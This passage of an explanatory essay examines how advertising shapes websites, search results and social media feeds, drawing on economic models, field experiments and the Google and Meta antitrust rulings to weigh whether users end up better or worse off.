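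where r is the interest rate, λ is how fast readers react, and k is the fraction of its profit per reader that the site gives up to make readers one unit better off. If r is 0.1, k is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, the site ends up with 75% of readers. If readers react half as fast, it settles for 50%. At a quarter of the original speed its best plan is to squeeze the readers it has until they are all gone.

A new site in this model starts with good articles and few ads, then cuts quality and adds ads as it grows. This resembles Doctorow's account of platform decay, except that readers are slow to respond rather than trapped. But an old publisher with more readers than it can profitably keep starts with poor articles and many ads, then raises quality and cuts ads as readers leave.

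### Ad blockers

Readers can also stay and install an ad blocker, which stops the ads from loading, so the site isn't paid for them. Suppose a site has 75 readers who will tolerate two ads a page and 25 who will tolerate six, and each ad earns a cent per reader. The site runs two ads and earns $2. If 50 of the less tolerant readers install blockers, two ads would earn only $1, while six would earn $1.50 from the 25 more tolerant readers. The site therefore switches to six ads, the remaining less tolerant readers leave or install blockers too, and the site has a quarter less money to spend on articles than it did before.

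In *Will Ad Blocking Break the Internet?*, Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan (2017) studied how losing ad revenue to ad blockers affected 2,574 sites. For each additional percentage point of visitors who blocked ads, a site's traffic rank worsened by about 0.6% over 35 months. In the version published in 2018, they estimate a 0.67% loss of traffic for each point and report that affected sites provided less content over time. If a fifth of visitors blocked ads, a site would lose roughly an eighth of its traffic and, by their estimate, about 30% of its revenue.

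Sites with technically minded readers probably had more blocking, and they might have lost traffic for other reasons. However, in the first seven months, before blocking was common enough to affect budgets, the sites that would later have the most blocking gained traffic compared with the others. This fits the idea that blockers make a site nicer to visit at first and budget cuts come later. The busiest fifth of sites showed no clear effect. They are more likely to sell some ads directly, at about five times the usual price, and blocking removes their cheapest ads first.

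The data came from PageFair, which employed Ryan and sold ways of getting ads past blockers. PageFair could check the paper for accuracy but had no control over the findings. Sites that installed its software were presumably already worried about ad blocking, so they may not be typical.

If the estimates are right, they suggest that advertising was paying for things readers valued. They also suggest that ad blocking resembles congestion, since each person who installs a blocker benefits but makes the site slightly worse for everyone else. But the ads had come to use a lot of data. Shiller and colleagues cite a 2015 New York Times test in which ads and other blockable material made up more than half of the data on 50 news sites' mobile home pages.

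Browser makers can limit ads too. In 2018 Google's Chrome began blocking all ads on sites that persisted with the formats users disliked most, such as pop-ups and videos that start playing with sound. Google sells ads, so it has reason both to keep web advertising tolerable and to stop people from blocking it altogether. In 2025 Chrome stopped running the full version of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, after Google changed its rules for browser extensions. Google said the new rules improved security and privacy.

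### Sites made for advertising

Some sites exist only to carry ads. These *made-for-advertising sites* typically buy cheap visitors through clickbait links elsewhere, then show them enough ads to cover the cost. In *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads*, Adalytics, a company that investigates online advertising, describes a visit to a single page that showed 67 ads for the brokerage Schwab in under ten minutes, as well as ads for dozens of other brands.

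For its *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade group, audited $123 million of its members' spending on automated ad auctions. Made-for-advertising sites received 21% of the ad views and 15% of the money, so a view on such a site cost about a third less than a view elsewhere. This explains why the sites appeal to buyers who are judged on price. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far more than anyone would check. The ANA blamed advertisers for chasing cheap views, and sellers for knowing more than buyers about what was being sold.

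The advertisers' response seems to have worked. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) put these sites' share of spending at 0.39% for the median advertiser in the third quarter of 2025. The average for web and mobile ads was 0.7%, so the drop is not only due to the switch to the median. The sample is a bigger limitation, because it covered only 21 advertisers, all in a programme for cleaning up ad buying. Over 80% of their spending went through private marketplaces, where buyers have more control over where their ads appear. Advertisers who watch their ad buying less closely may still be spending a lot on these sites.

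Advertisers still waste a lot of money in other ways. By the second quarter of 2026, only 45.1% of the money in the audit bought ads that met the group's standards, and ANA (2026) called this share a record. The standards required ads to be viewable, measurable, and on sites that were neither fraudulent nor made for advertising. Much of the rest of the money went to middlemen.

Advertisers were paying for terrible websites. At least among those in the audit, this spending largely stopped once they found out what they were buying, though they continued to advertise.

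### When readers cannot tell good from bad

Readers face a similar problem, because they often can't judge an article until they have read some of it. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, work out when good content can survive this. In their model, writers can make good articles at a cost or bad ones for nothing, and both earn the same per view. Readers can choose carefully, which takes effort, or read at random. Good articles can survive only if

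mσ(1 − σ)(b_H − b_L) > c_A

where m is the number of articles, σ the share of them a reader has time for, b_H − b_L the extra benefit of a good article over a bad one, and c_A the effort of choosing carefully.

Suppose there are 20 articles, ten of them good, and a reader has time for ten. A careful reader picks all ten good ones, while a careless reader picks five on average. If a good article is worth 1 more to the reader than a bad one, choosing carefully is worth 5. It can't be worth more than that, because with fewer good articles the careful reader runs out of them, and with more the careless reader gets more of them by chance. If choosing carefully takes effort equivalent to a loss of 10, no reader does it, so good articles get no more views than bad ones and writers stop making them.

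The condition does not depend on the payment per view. When readers don't distinguish good articles from bad ones, higher ad rates can't preserve quality, because they raise revenue from bad articles just as much as from good ones.

When choosing carefully is worth the effort, a few careful readers may be enough to make most articles good. In one of the paper's examples, a good article is worth 3 more to a reader than a bad one, and the effort of choosing carefully offsets 2 of that gain. There are 100 readers, each view earns 1, and a good article costs 2 to make. The formulas then give a steady state in which 93% of articles are good although fewer than 4% of readers are careful. But good articles are very cheap to make in this example. If one cost 40, about three-quarters of readers would have to be careful.

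An increase in the number of articles does not by itself cause a collapse. If the number rises from 20 to 200 and the reader still has time for ten, the maximum benefit of care rises from 5 to 9.5. The danger is that the extra articles make good ones harder to find, and Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI-generated content could do this. They have not tested the model on data, and it leaves out reputation, which many readers use to choose what to read.

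### Paid results and their labels

A good search engine helps people choose carefully with little effort, so it matters a great deal whether people can trust its results. In an appendix to their 1998 paper on the search engine, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When they searched for "cellular phone", their prototype's top result was a study of the dangers of phoning while driving. They thought a company that sold ads to phone makers would have trouble justifying that result. They also pointed out that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want.

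Google began selling ads two years later. For years, a coloured background set the ads at the top of the page apart from the other results. In 2013 Google replaced the background with a small yellow "Ad" label. The label later turned green, the same colour as the web addresses in ordinary results, and in 2020 it turned black on desktop computers. The Federal Trade Commission had told search engines in 2002 to mark paid results clearly, and it wrote to them again in 2013, saying that the differences between paid and ordinary results had become less noticeable.

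The ads also took up more of the space that people look at first. In 2016 Google removed the text ads beside its desktop results and raised the maximum number above them from three to four on searches where people seemed ready to buy. In October 2025 it reversed course somewhat by grouping text ads under one "Sponsored results" heading and adding a button to hide them.

Labels affect what people click. In *Advertising Disclosures*, Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) changed the wording of ad labels for a random group of search users. People who saw "Paid Advertisements" clicked 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links", and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". Some of the lost clicks probably came from people who had not realised they were clicking on ads. Others may have come from people who understood the old label but found the new one off-putting, so the 25% drop may overstate how many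 were fooled.

### Evidence from the Google antitrust case

In August 2024 a federal court held that Google had illegally monopolised general search and the text ads shown with search results. The court found that Google did this through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024).

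A study that Google carried out in 2020 found that the company would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. The judge, Amit Mehta, took this as a sign of monopoly power, much like the ability to raise prices. But the study did not show that Google had actually made its results worse, and Mehta also called Google "the industry's highest quality search engine".

Internal emails show people at Google arguing about the same temptation. In early 2019, with search revenue behind target, executives declared a "Code Yellow", an internal alarm that pulls in staff to fix an urgent problem. Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried that search was "getting too close to the money" and pointed out that Google could easily get people to search more by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction. Google has said that its advertising systems do not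 affect its ordinary results. The emails don't disprove that, but they do show that Gomes, who was in charge of search quality, felt under pressure from the people in charge of revenue.

The evidence that Google harmed advertisers is stronger. In a simplified version of its auction, Google ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the chance of a click, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a shoe shop bids $4 a click and its ad has a 10% chance of being clicked, while a rival bids $5 and its ad has a 4% chance. The shop's ad is worth 40 cents per search and the rival's 20 cents, so the shop wins and pays $2 a click.

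If Google treats the rival's chance as 6%, the shop has to pay $3, and at 9% the rival wins, even though searchers are less than half as likely to want its ad. The ruling describes a real adjustment of this kind, known as "squashing". The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement* quotes "Rank ads sub-optimally in exchange for more revenue". The department's lawyers naturally picked the most damaging phrases they could find, but Mehta largely agreed with them on prices. He wrote that Google had used "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks" to charge more without fear of losing advertisers, in a passage quoted in AdExchanger's *Noteworthy Nuggets From The 286-Page Search Antitrust Ruling Against Google*.

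Mehta also found that the ads had become worse for the companies that buy them. Google gave advertisers less information about which searches their ads appeared on, and no longer let them opt out of having their keywords matched to similar ones. But Mehta did not accept the department's claim that Google had a monopoly in all search advertising, including product ads on sites such as Amazon.

In Anderson and Coate's model, a station with market power raises its price by selling fewer ads, so its audience sees fewer of them. Google could charge advertisers more by adjusting its auction, without reducing the number of ads searchers saw. In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to disclose important changes to its ad auctions, but declined to make it sell Chrome.

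### Search spam

Advertising can also spoil search results indirectly, by funding sites that fill them with junk. Many review sites earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something, so they write pages mainly to rank well. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of review pages on the web carried commission links, but most of the pages in the results did. Higher-ranked pages also tended to show signs of poorer writing.

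The study covered one spam-prone kind of search over a single year, so it could not compare Google's results with those of earlier years, though many people took it as proof that Google had gotten worse. Google's updates reduced the spam, usually only briefly, and its results contained somewhat less commission-driven spam at the end of the year than at the start.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. In March 2024 Google announced new rules against mass-produced pages and against reputable sites that rent space to spammers. It later said its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 45%. Some publishers lost income under the rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was demoting them unfairly. AI answers have since changed the results page.

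### An experiment in which people preferred more ads

Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, found that people searched more when they saw more ads, which suggests that search ads are not only a nuisance people accept in exchange for free results. Their experiment covered 3.3 million American users of an unnamed search engine for two months in 2017. Half of the users saw the normal page. For the other half, the search engine moved 17% of the ads in the main column to the side, where people notice them less, and ordinary results moved up to fill the gaps.

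| | Normal page compared with fewer main-column ads |
|---|---|
| Ads in the main column | +20% |
| Clicks on ads | +4.2% |
| Clicks on ordinary results | −0.8% |
| Searches | +2.5% |
| Search engine's revenue | +4.3% to +14.6% |

More searches are not always a good sign, as Gomes noted. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that when a bug made Bing show very poor results, searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked better compared with the poor results.

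Sahni and Zhang give good reasons to doubt that frustration explains the extra searching. People who saw more ads made more separate visits, which frustrated users would be unlikely to do. The extra searching began at least a day after the extra ad clicks and continued after the experiment ended. The effect was larger among people who had previously looked for a rival search engine, who could most easily have left.

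The experiment compared the normal number of ads with slightly fewer, so it doesn't show what would happen if a search engine doubled them. The ads that moved had all passed a quality threshold, and a coding error forced the researchers to leave out frequent users. People's behaviour also reflects only the drawbacks they notice. If advertisers raise prices to cover the cost of their ads, nobody will blame the search engine. Kinni (2024) reports in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* that Sahni himself doesn't claim that all search ads are good.

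### When an ad is useful information

The likely explanation for the result is that advertisers sometimes have information the search engine lacks. Search engines rank a site partly by how many other sites link to it, and a bakery that opened last month has hardly any links. Its owner knows whether the bread is good. If it is, customers will come back, so the owner can afford to pay for their first click.

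Several of Sahni and Zhang's findings fit this. The newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent. Ads increased use of the search engine most when the ordinary results were repetitive or rarely clicked, and in states where more local businesses had recently set up websites. By contrast, eBay's ads on searches for its own name gave people no new information, because they had already typed the name and the free link was on the same page.

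Paying for an ad can also be a sign of confidence in the product. Nair and Sahni (2016) found that restaurants got more business when a search app clearly labelled their listings as ads. *Quality Certificates Alleviate Consumer Aversion to Sponsored Search Advertising* describes a field experiment that varied how noticeable the labels were on a large e-commerce platform. Shoppers there reacted badly to sponsored listings, but they minded less when the product had a certificate of quality. People seem to trust an ad more when they have another reason to think the seller is good.

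An auction favours the advertisers that profit most from a click. A bakery makes its profit from customers who like the bread and return, so its bid is some indication of how useful the ad is. But a payday lender can outbid a cheaper lender because it charges borrowers more. Google banned ads for payday loans in 2016.

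## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

Unlike a search, which usually ends when someone finds an answer, a social media feed has no natural end. The company that runs the feed earns more from ads the longer people scroll, so it has a reason to pick posts that keep them scrolling. Advertising can therefore change the content of the feed as well as the number of ads in it.

### Why companies try to raise time spent

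A social network's revenue from each user is

hours of use × ads per hour × price per ad

Someone who scrolls for 20 hours a month and sees 60 ads an hour, at half a cent each, earns the platform $6. Raising any of the three figures by 10% adds 60 cents. But advertisers' demand limits the price, and more ads per hour drive some people away. More gripping content increases the hours people spend without driving them away, at least at first.

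Two experiments at Meta, described in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), show that content affects how long people use an app much more than ads do. Facebook shows no ads to a small group of users, and they spend only 7% more time on it. When Instagram introduced Reels, a stream of short videos by strangers, it withheld them from a control group. Users who got Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app.

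### How a ranking system works

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred at most. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes how a typical platform narrows these down. Software removes clearly illegal posts and picks candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows. A model then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or linger on each one. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by score, a method called *engagement ranking*. It then inserts ads between them.

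Twitter published its weights in 2023. The table applies three of them to two invented posts.

| | Weight | Friend's new job | Stranger's insult to the user's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 30% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 13.5 | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of opening the replies and staying two minutes | 10 | 1% | 8% |
| Score | | 0.52 | 1.63 |
| Expected viewing time | | 10 seconds | 25 seconds |
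| User's rating the next day | | 4 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

The insult goes to the top of the feed, although the user would much rather have seen the news about the job. A reply counts 27 times as much as a like, whether the reply is angry or friendly.

Twitter also subtracted 74 times the chance that the user would block or mute the author or ask to see fewer posts like it. A 2% chance of that would have put the friend's post first. So a ranking system can account for dislike, but few people press those buttons, so the model has little data to learn from.

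### Why behaviour can mislead

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it to make the guest happy. But the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The deliberate side decides whether to open the app and wants to read a certain amount. But some posts are gripping enough that the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one before the deliberate side can object. If q is the chance after each post that the person still wants more, and p is the chance that a post is gripping in this way, an average visit lasts

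1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

posts. The first part is what the person wanted to read and the second is the excess. Suppose each wanted post is worth 1.5 to the reader, an excess post is worth nothing, and reading either kind uses up time worth 1.

| | Wanted posts | Excess posts | Length of visit | Reader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (q = 90%, p = 50%) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More worthwhile content (q = 92.3%) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
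| More gripping content (p = 80%) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more gripping (p = 90%) | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

Each of the first two changes lengthens the visit from 11 posts to 14, so a company that measures only time spent cannot tell them apart. In the last row, the reader realizes that a visit would waste time and quits the app. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the app's heaviest users.

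Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that sells no advertising and only wants to make its users happy. The platform still gets this wrong because it treats what people do as proof of what they want. They also think some gripping content is good for users, and that the platform should keep showing it.

### Feeds compared with what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for this gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they had 806 users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. They left out ads, mixed the two sets and asked users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

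The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also left people feeling worse about that side. People still liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. The political tweets were the only ranked ones they liked less, by 0.18. These results support the critics' view of political tweets but not of the feed as a whole.

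Milli and colleagues then worked out what each person would have seen if Twitter had ranked the tweets by that person's own answers. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger and more happiness. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and people may enjoy reading them. The simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already picked for engagement, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

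*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 715 American users, found a similar gap in values. It used a language model to label posts with values such as caring and tradition. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match the values those people said they held (average correlation 0.30), while the posts that X's ranking promoted tended slightly to conflict with them (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

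Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to and that X's ranking treats those replies as interest, as would happen with the insult in the example. But they have little evidence for this, because replies made up less than 7% of the 961 likes, reposts and replies they recorded.

### What happens when toxic posts disappear

If unpleasant posts keep people scrolling, removing them should cost a platform money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this without the platforms' help in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For a random group of them, the extension secretly hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, removing about 7% of posts, comments and replies.

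The people in this group spent 9% less time on Facebook than they otherwise would have. They also saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. The researchers estimate that the platforms lost about $440 in total, at typical ad prices. People's own posts were also 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension did not edit them.

Users whose feeds the extension filtered spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 1.8 more minutes a day on sites where it hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that cleans up its feed when its rivals do not may therefore send some of its users to them.

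People may spend less time on Facebook when toxic posts are hidden even if they disliked those posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though they gained nothing by doing so. The researchers also asked people how much they would have to be paid to read similar posts again. There were signs that people wanted more money for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that they disliked what had made them click. They didn't want more for a post that merely contained swearing, and they found it more entertaining than a version without it.

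### Feeds without ranking

Critics sometimes propose dropping the ranking altogether. Kalra (2025) tested an extreme version of this in an experiment on 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. When the app chose posts at random, people saw 27% less toxic content, but they used the app 35% less. Most of that drop in use probably has nothing to do with toxicity, since random videos are usually boring.

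A gentler alternative is to show the newest posts first. Before the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta to switch some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. So Facebook's ranking had been filtering out some untrustworthy content as well as promoting some uncivil posts.

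The chronological feed had no significant effect on how polarised people were. That does not rule out an effect of ranking on politics as a whole, because other people's feeds and the rewards for writing posts stayed the same. However, in an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that turning on the ranked feed moved people's political opinions to the right, and that the change persisted after users went back to a chronological feed.

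### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook originally ranked posts to increase clicks, likes, comments and total time on the site, according to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly among friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

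In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave the Wall Street Journal internal documents about the change. They showed that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment up to 30. They also showed a less generous motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling during 2017, and staff worried that people would eventually stop using Facebook. The company was willing to have users spend less time on the site at first if that kept them from leaving later.

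Facebook's researchers later concluded that the new weights had unhealthy side effects, especially on politics and news. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". European political parties told the company that they had begun to post more attacks because attacks now spread further. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Staff proposed ending the boost for posts that the model predicted would be reshared through long chains of people. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg resisted extending the change if it would materially reduce interactions.

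The leaked documents are a selection, and a political party may find it convenient to blame Facebook for its own attack ads. But Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that studies inside and outside the company have found that reshared content tends to be more divisive.

A platform can sometimes clean up its feed without reducing user activity. Facebook had given the angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, and in September 2020 it cut the weight to zero. The Washington Post reported from the same leak that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity did not fall. Facebook had therefore shown users a worse feed for years without benefiting from it.

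### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much people use social media against their own wishes. Their 2020 experiment involved about 2,000 American adults. Paying participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of apps such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube reduced that use by 56 minutes a day. Their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that it is partly a habit.

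Another group was given a tool for limiting their own future use, but no payment for cutting back. They spent 22 fewer minutes a day on these apps. People who were happy with their use would have had no reason to set limits that constrained it.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If the ad load and price stay the same, about 31% of a platform's advertising revenue would come from time people would rather have spent on something else. The estimate depends on the researchers' model of habits, and it doesn't show how much of the unwanted time is due to ranking, since people also lose self-control over television and snacks.

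### The ruling in the FTC's case against Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly and had since let its apps get worse. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC. He found that Facebook and Instagram now compete with TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta has no monopoly in that wider market.

The FTC's first complaint about quality was that Meta had steadily raised its ad load, which the court measured as the share of posts that are ads. Boasberg thought users dislike ads, but only slightly. Meta estimated that an 80% cut in teenagers' ad load would lead them to use Facebook just 3% more often. In Europe, where Meta sells ad-free versions for €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps, fewer than 0.01% of users have bought one.

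Boasberg also thought the ads had improved. He reasoned that Meta was probably already showing as many ads as people would tolerate, so it could profitably add more only if each one had become less annoying. As further evidence, he noted that people had become more likely to buy something after seeing an ad.

Meta's ad load could have risen even if people found each ad as annoying as before. In models like Anderson and Coate's, a company also adds ads when more advertisers want the space, and better targeting brings in more advertisers.

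The FTC also complained that Meta had neglected posts from friends, which users say they want. Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content. Boasberg found that this was largely because friends post less. He also trusted what users do more than what they say. When Facebook raised or lowered the amount of friends' content by 20%, the time users spent hardly changed, whereas Reels increased it greatly.

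Kleinberg and colleagues warn about that inference. In their model, people decide deliberately whether to visit, but a longer visit may or may not be a better one. The most useful results from the Reels experiment are therefore that people opened Instagram over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. These results suggest that people valued Reels, though by much less than the extra time implies. Even opening the app may be partly a habit rather than a deliberate choice.

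Boasberg dismissed surveys of how people feel about Facebook because the answers mostly follow the news about the company. This objection does not apply to the Twitter study, in which people rated individual tweets. Boasberg found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the apps of ten years ago, but he left open whether today's apps would be better if Meta had more competition.

### The trials over addictive design

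Juries have been less sympathetic to Meta. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found against the company in the state's child safety lawsuit. The next day, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designing their services to be addictive and harming a young woman who began using them as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June, the judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July.

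A second trial in Los Angeles, against Meta and Snap, reached jury selection in late October. Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) reports that it is the second such case with individual plaintiffs to go to trial. States are also suing Meta, with potentially a trillion dollars at stake, according to Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial*.

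These cases are about features such as endless scrolling, but it is hard to separate the design of a feed from the posts in it, because endless scrolling would not hold people's attention if the posts were dull. A verdict about one young woman is also weak evidence about the average user. Even some of Meta's critics are uneasy about the verdicts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns people to think about what they are applauding.

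### Would a subscription service rank for engagement too?

Subscription services also try to hold people's attention. Netflix began playing the next episode automatically about ten years before it sold any ads, and its chief executive said in 2017 that it was competing with sleep. People who watch a lot are less likely to cancel, so even a company without advertisers has a reason to predict what subscribers will watch and show it first.

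But an extra hour is worth less to a subscription service, which earns nothing from it if the subscriber was going to renew anyway. An ad-funded service can fill the hour with ads. In the example with the impulsive reader, suppose an ad-funded platform earns one cent per post. It would prefer the more gripping feed, with 14 posts a visit, to the original, with 11, and would keep making the feed more gripping until the reader was about to quit. A subscription service can charge no more than the reader gains, which is 4 with the original feed and only 1 with the more gripping one, so it would do best to remove the excess posts entirely.

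This advantage depends on people knowing, when they decide whether to pay, how much time they will waste. Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so they would probably pay too much for a gripping feed. The service would also need to measure more than viewing time to tell which kind of feed it had.

Subscriptions might not make a network more civil. In a model from *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), a subscription platform is less likely than an ad-funded one to remove extreme posts. When it does remove them, the most extreme post it allows is only 58% as extreme as the most extreme one an ad-funded platform allows.

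Advertisers can also push a platform to reduce abuse, because they don't want their brands next to it, but this pressure seems weak. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers said they were worried about where their ads appeared. The average price of a thousand ad views there fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but rose to $2.23 in 2024, according to figures that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite.

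Meta's ad-free plan in Europe would be a good test of how much advertising affects the feed, since Meta earns nothing extra when those subscribers scroll for longer. But fewer than one user in 10,000 subscribes, so Meta has little reason to build a different feed for them.

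## Whether users of ad-funded social media end up worse off

*Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control problems cause about 31% of social media use, but people may value the rest enough to make up for it. To find out whether users end up worse off overall, researchers have asked people how much money they would want for giving up a service, and have paid some of them to do it.

### What people want for quitting

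Because a free service has no price to show how much people value it, economists measure *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which someone would give the service up, usually for a month. People might exaggerate, so many studies use a lottery that rewards honesty. You name your amount, and a computer picks an offer at random. You quit and receive the offer if it is higher than your amount, but keep your account and get nothing if it is lower.

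Suppose Facebook is worth $50 a month to you. If you ask for $80 and the computer offers $70, you miss a deal that would have left you $20 better off. If you ask for $30 and the computer offers $40, you have to quit for $10 less than Facebook is worth to you. So your best answer is $50. To save money, researchers carry out the deal with only a few randomly chosen participants.

Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, used this method and a similar one with 19,923 American users. The average value of a month's access ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. They estimate that each of the four platforms they studied gives Americans $53 billion to $215 billion a year in *consumer surplus*, the value people get beyond what they pay.

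The amount users want for giving up Facebook depends a lot on whom researchers ask. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) lists American studies, including its own, in which the median user wanted $48, $49, $64 or $100 to leave Facebook for a month. Facebook earned about $16 a month per user in the United States and Canada in early 2022, so by this measure, even the lowest figure means users got about three times as much from Facebook as advertisers paid.

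### When people stay because everyone else does

In the broadcasting models, a free programme leaves no viewer worse off, because anyone can switch it off. This assumes that switching off puts you in the same position as if the programme did not exist, which may not be true of quitting a social network. If your classmates arrange their parties on Instagram, you miss the parties when you quit, whereas your classmates would arrange them some other way if nobody had Instagram.

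Suppose a student who uses an app that none of her classmates have wastes time worth $20 a month. For every 10% of her classmates who join, the app becomes $1 more useful to her, but being left out becomes $5 worse. The table compares her well-being with what it would be if the app didn't exist.

| Classmates on the app | If she uses it | If she stays off | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$20 | $0 | Stays off |
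| 30% | −$17 | −$15 | Stays off |
| 50% | −$15 | −$25 | Joins |
| All | −$10 | −$50 | Stays on unless someone pays her $40 |

Once everyone is on the app, she would want $40 to quit, so a researcher would record a consumer surplus of $40, even though she would pay $10 for the app not to exist. If being left out cost her $70 instead of $50, her measured surplus would rise to $60, although the app would be no better for her.

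Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, describe this as a trap and define two measures of what a free service is worth to a user:

- quitting alone: u(1, X) − u(0, X)
- no service at all: u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Here u is the person's well-being, the first number in brackets is 1 for someone who uses the service and 0 for someone who doesn't, and X is the share of other people who use it. The standard studies measure the first quantity, which equals the second only if other people's use doesn't affect people who don't use the service. Someone is in a trap when the first quantity is positive and the second is negative.

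### The campus experiment

Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth looked for this trap among American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users how much money they would want to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. They then asked how much the students would want if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate.

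Finally, each student chose between keeping the accounts open and shutting down those of all participants at their university, including their own. The researchers promised to pay the other participants just enough to make up for a shutdown. To measure how strongly students wanted one, the researchers offered them money to keep the accounts open, so students mostly "paid" for a shutdown by turning money down.

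| Four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users want for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they want if others have been asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay something | 60% | 46% |
| Average amount non-users would pay for everyone to quit | $65 | $39 |

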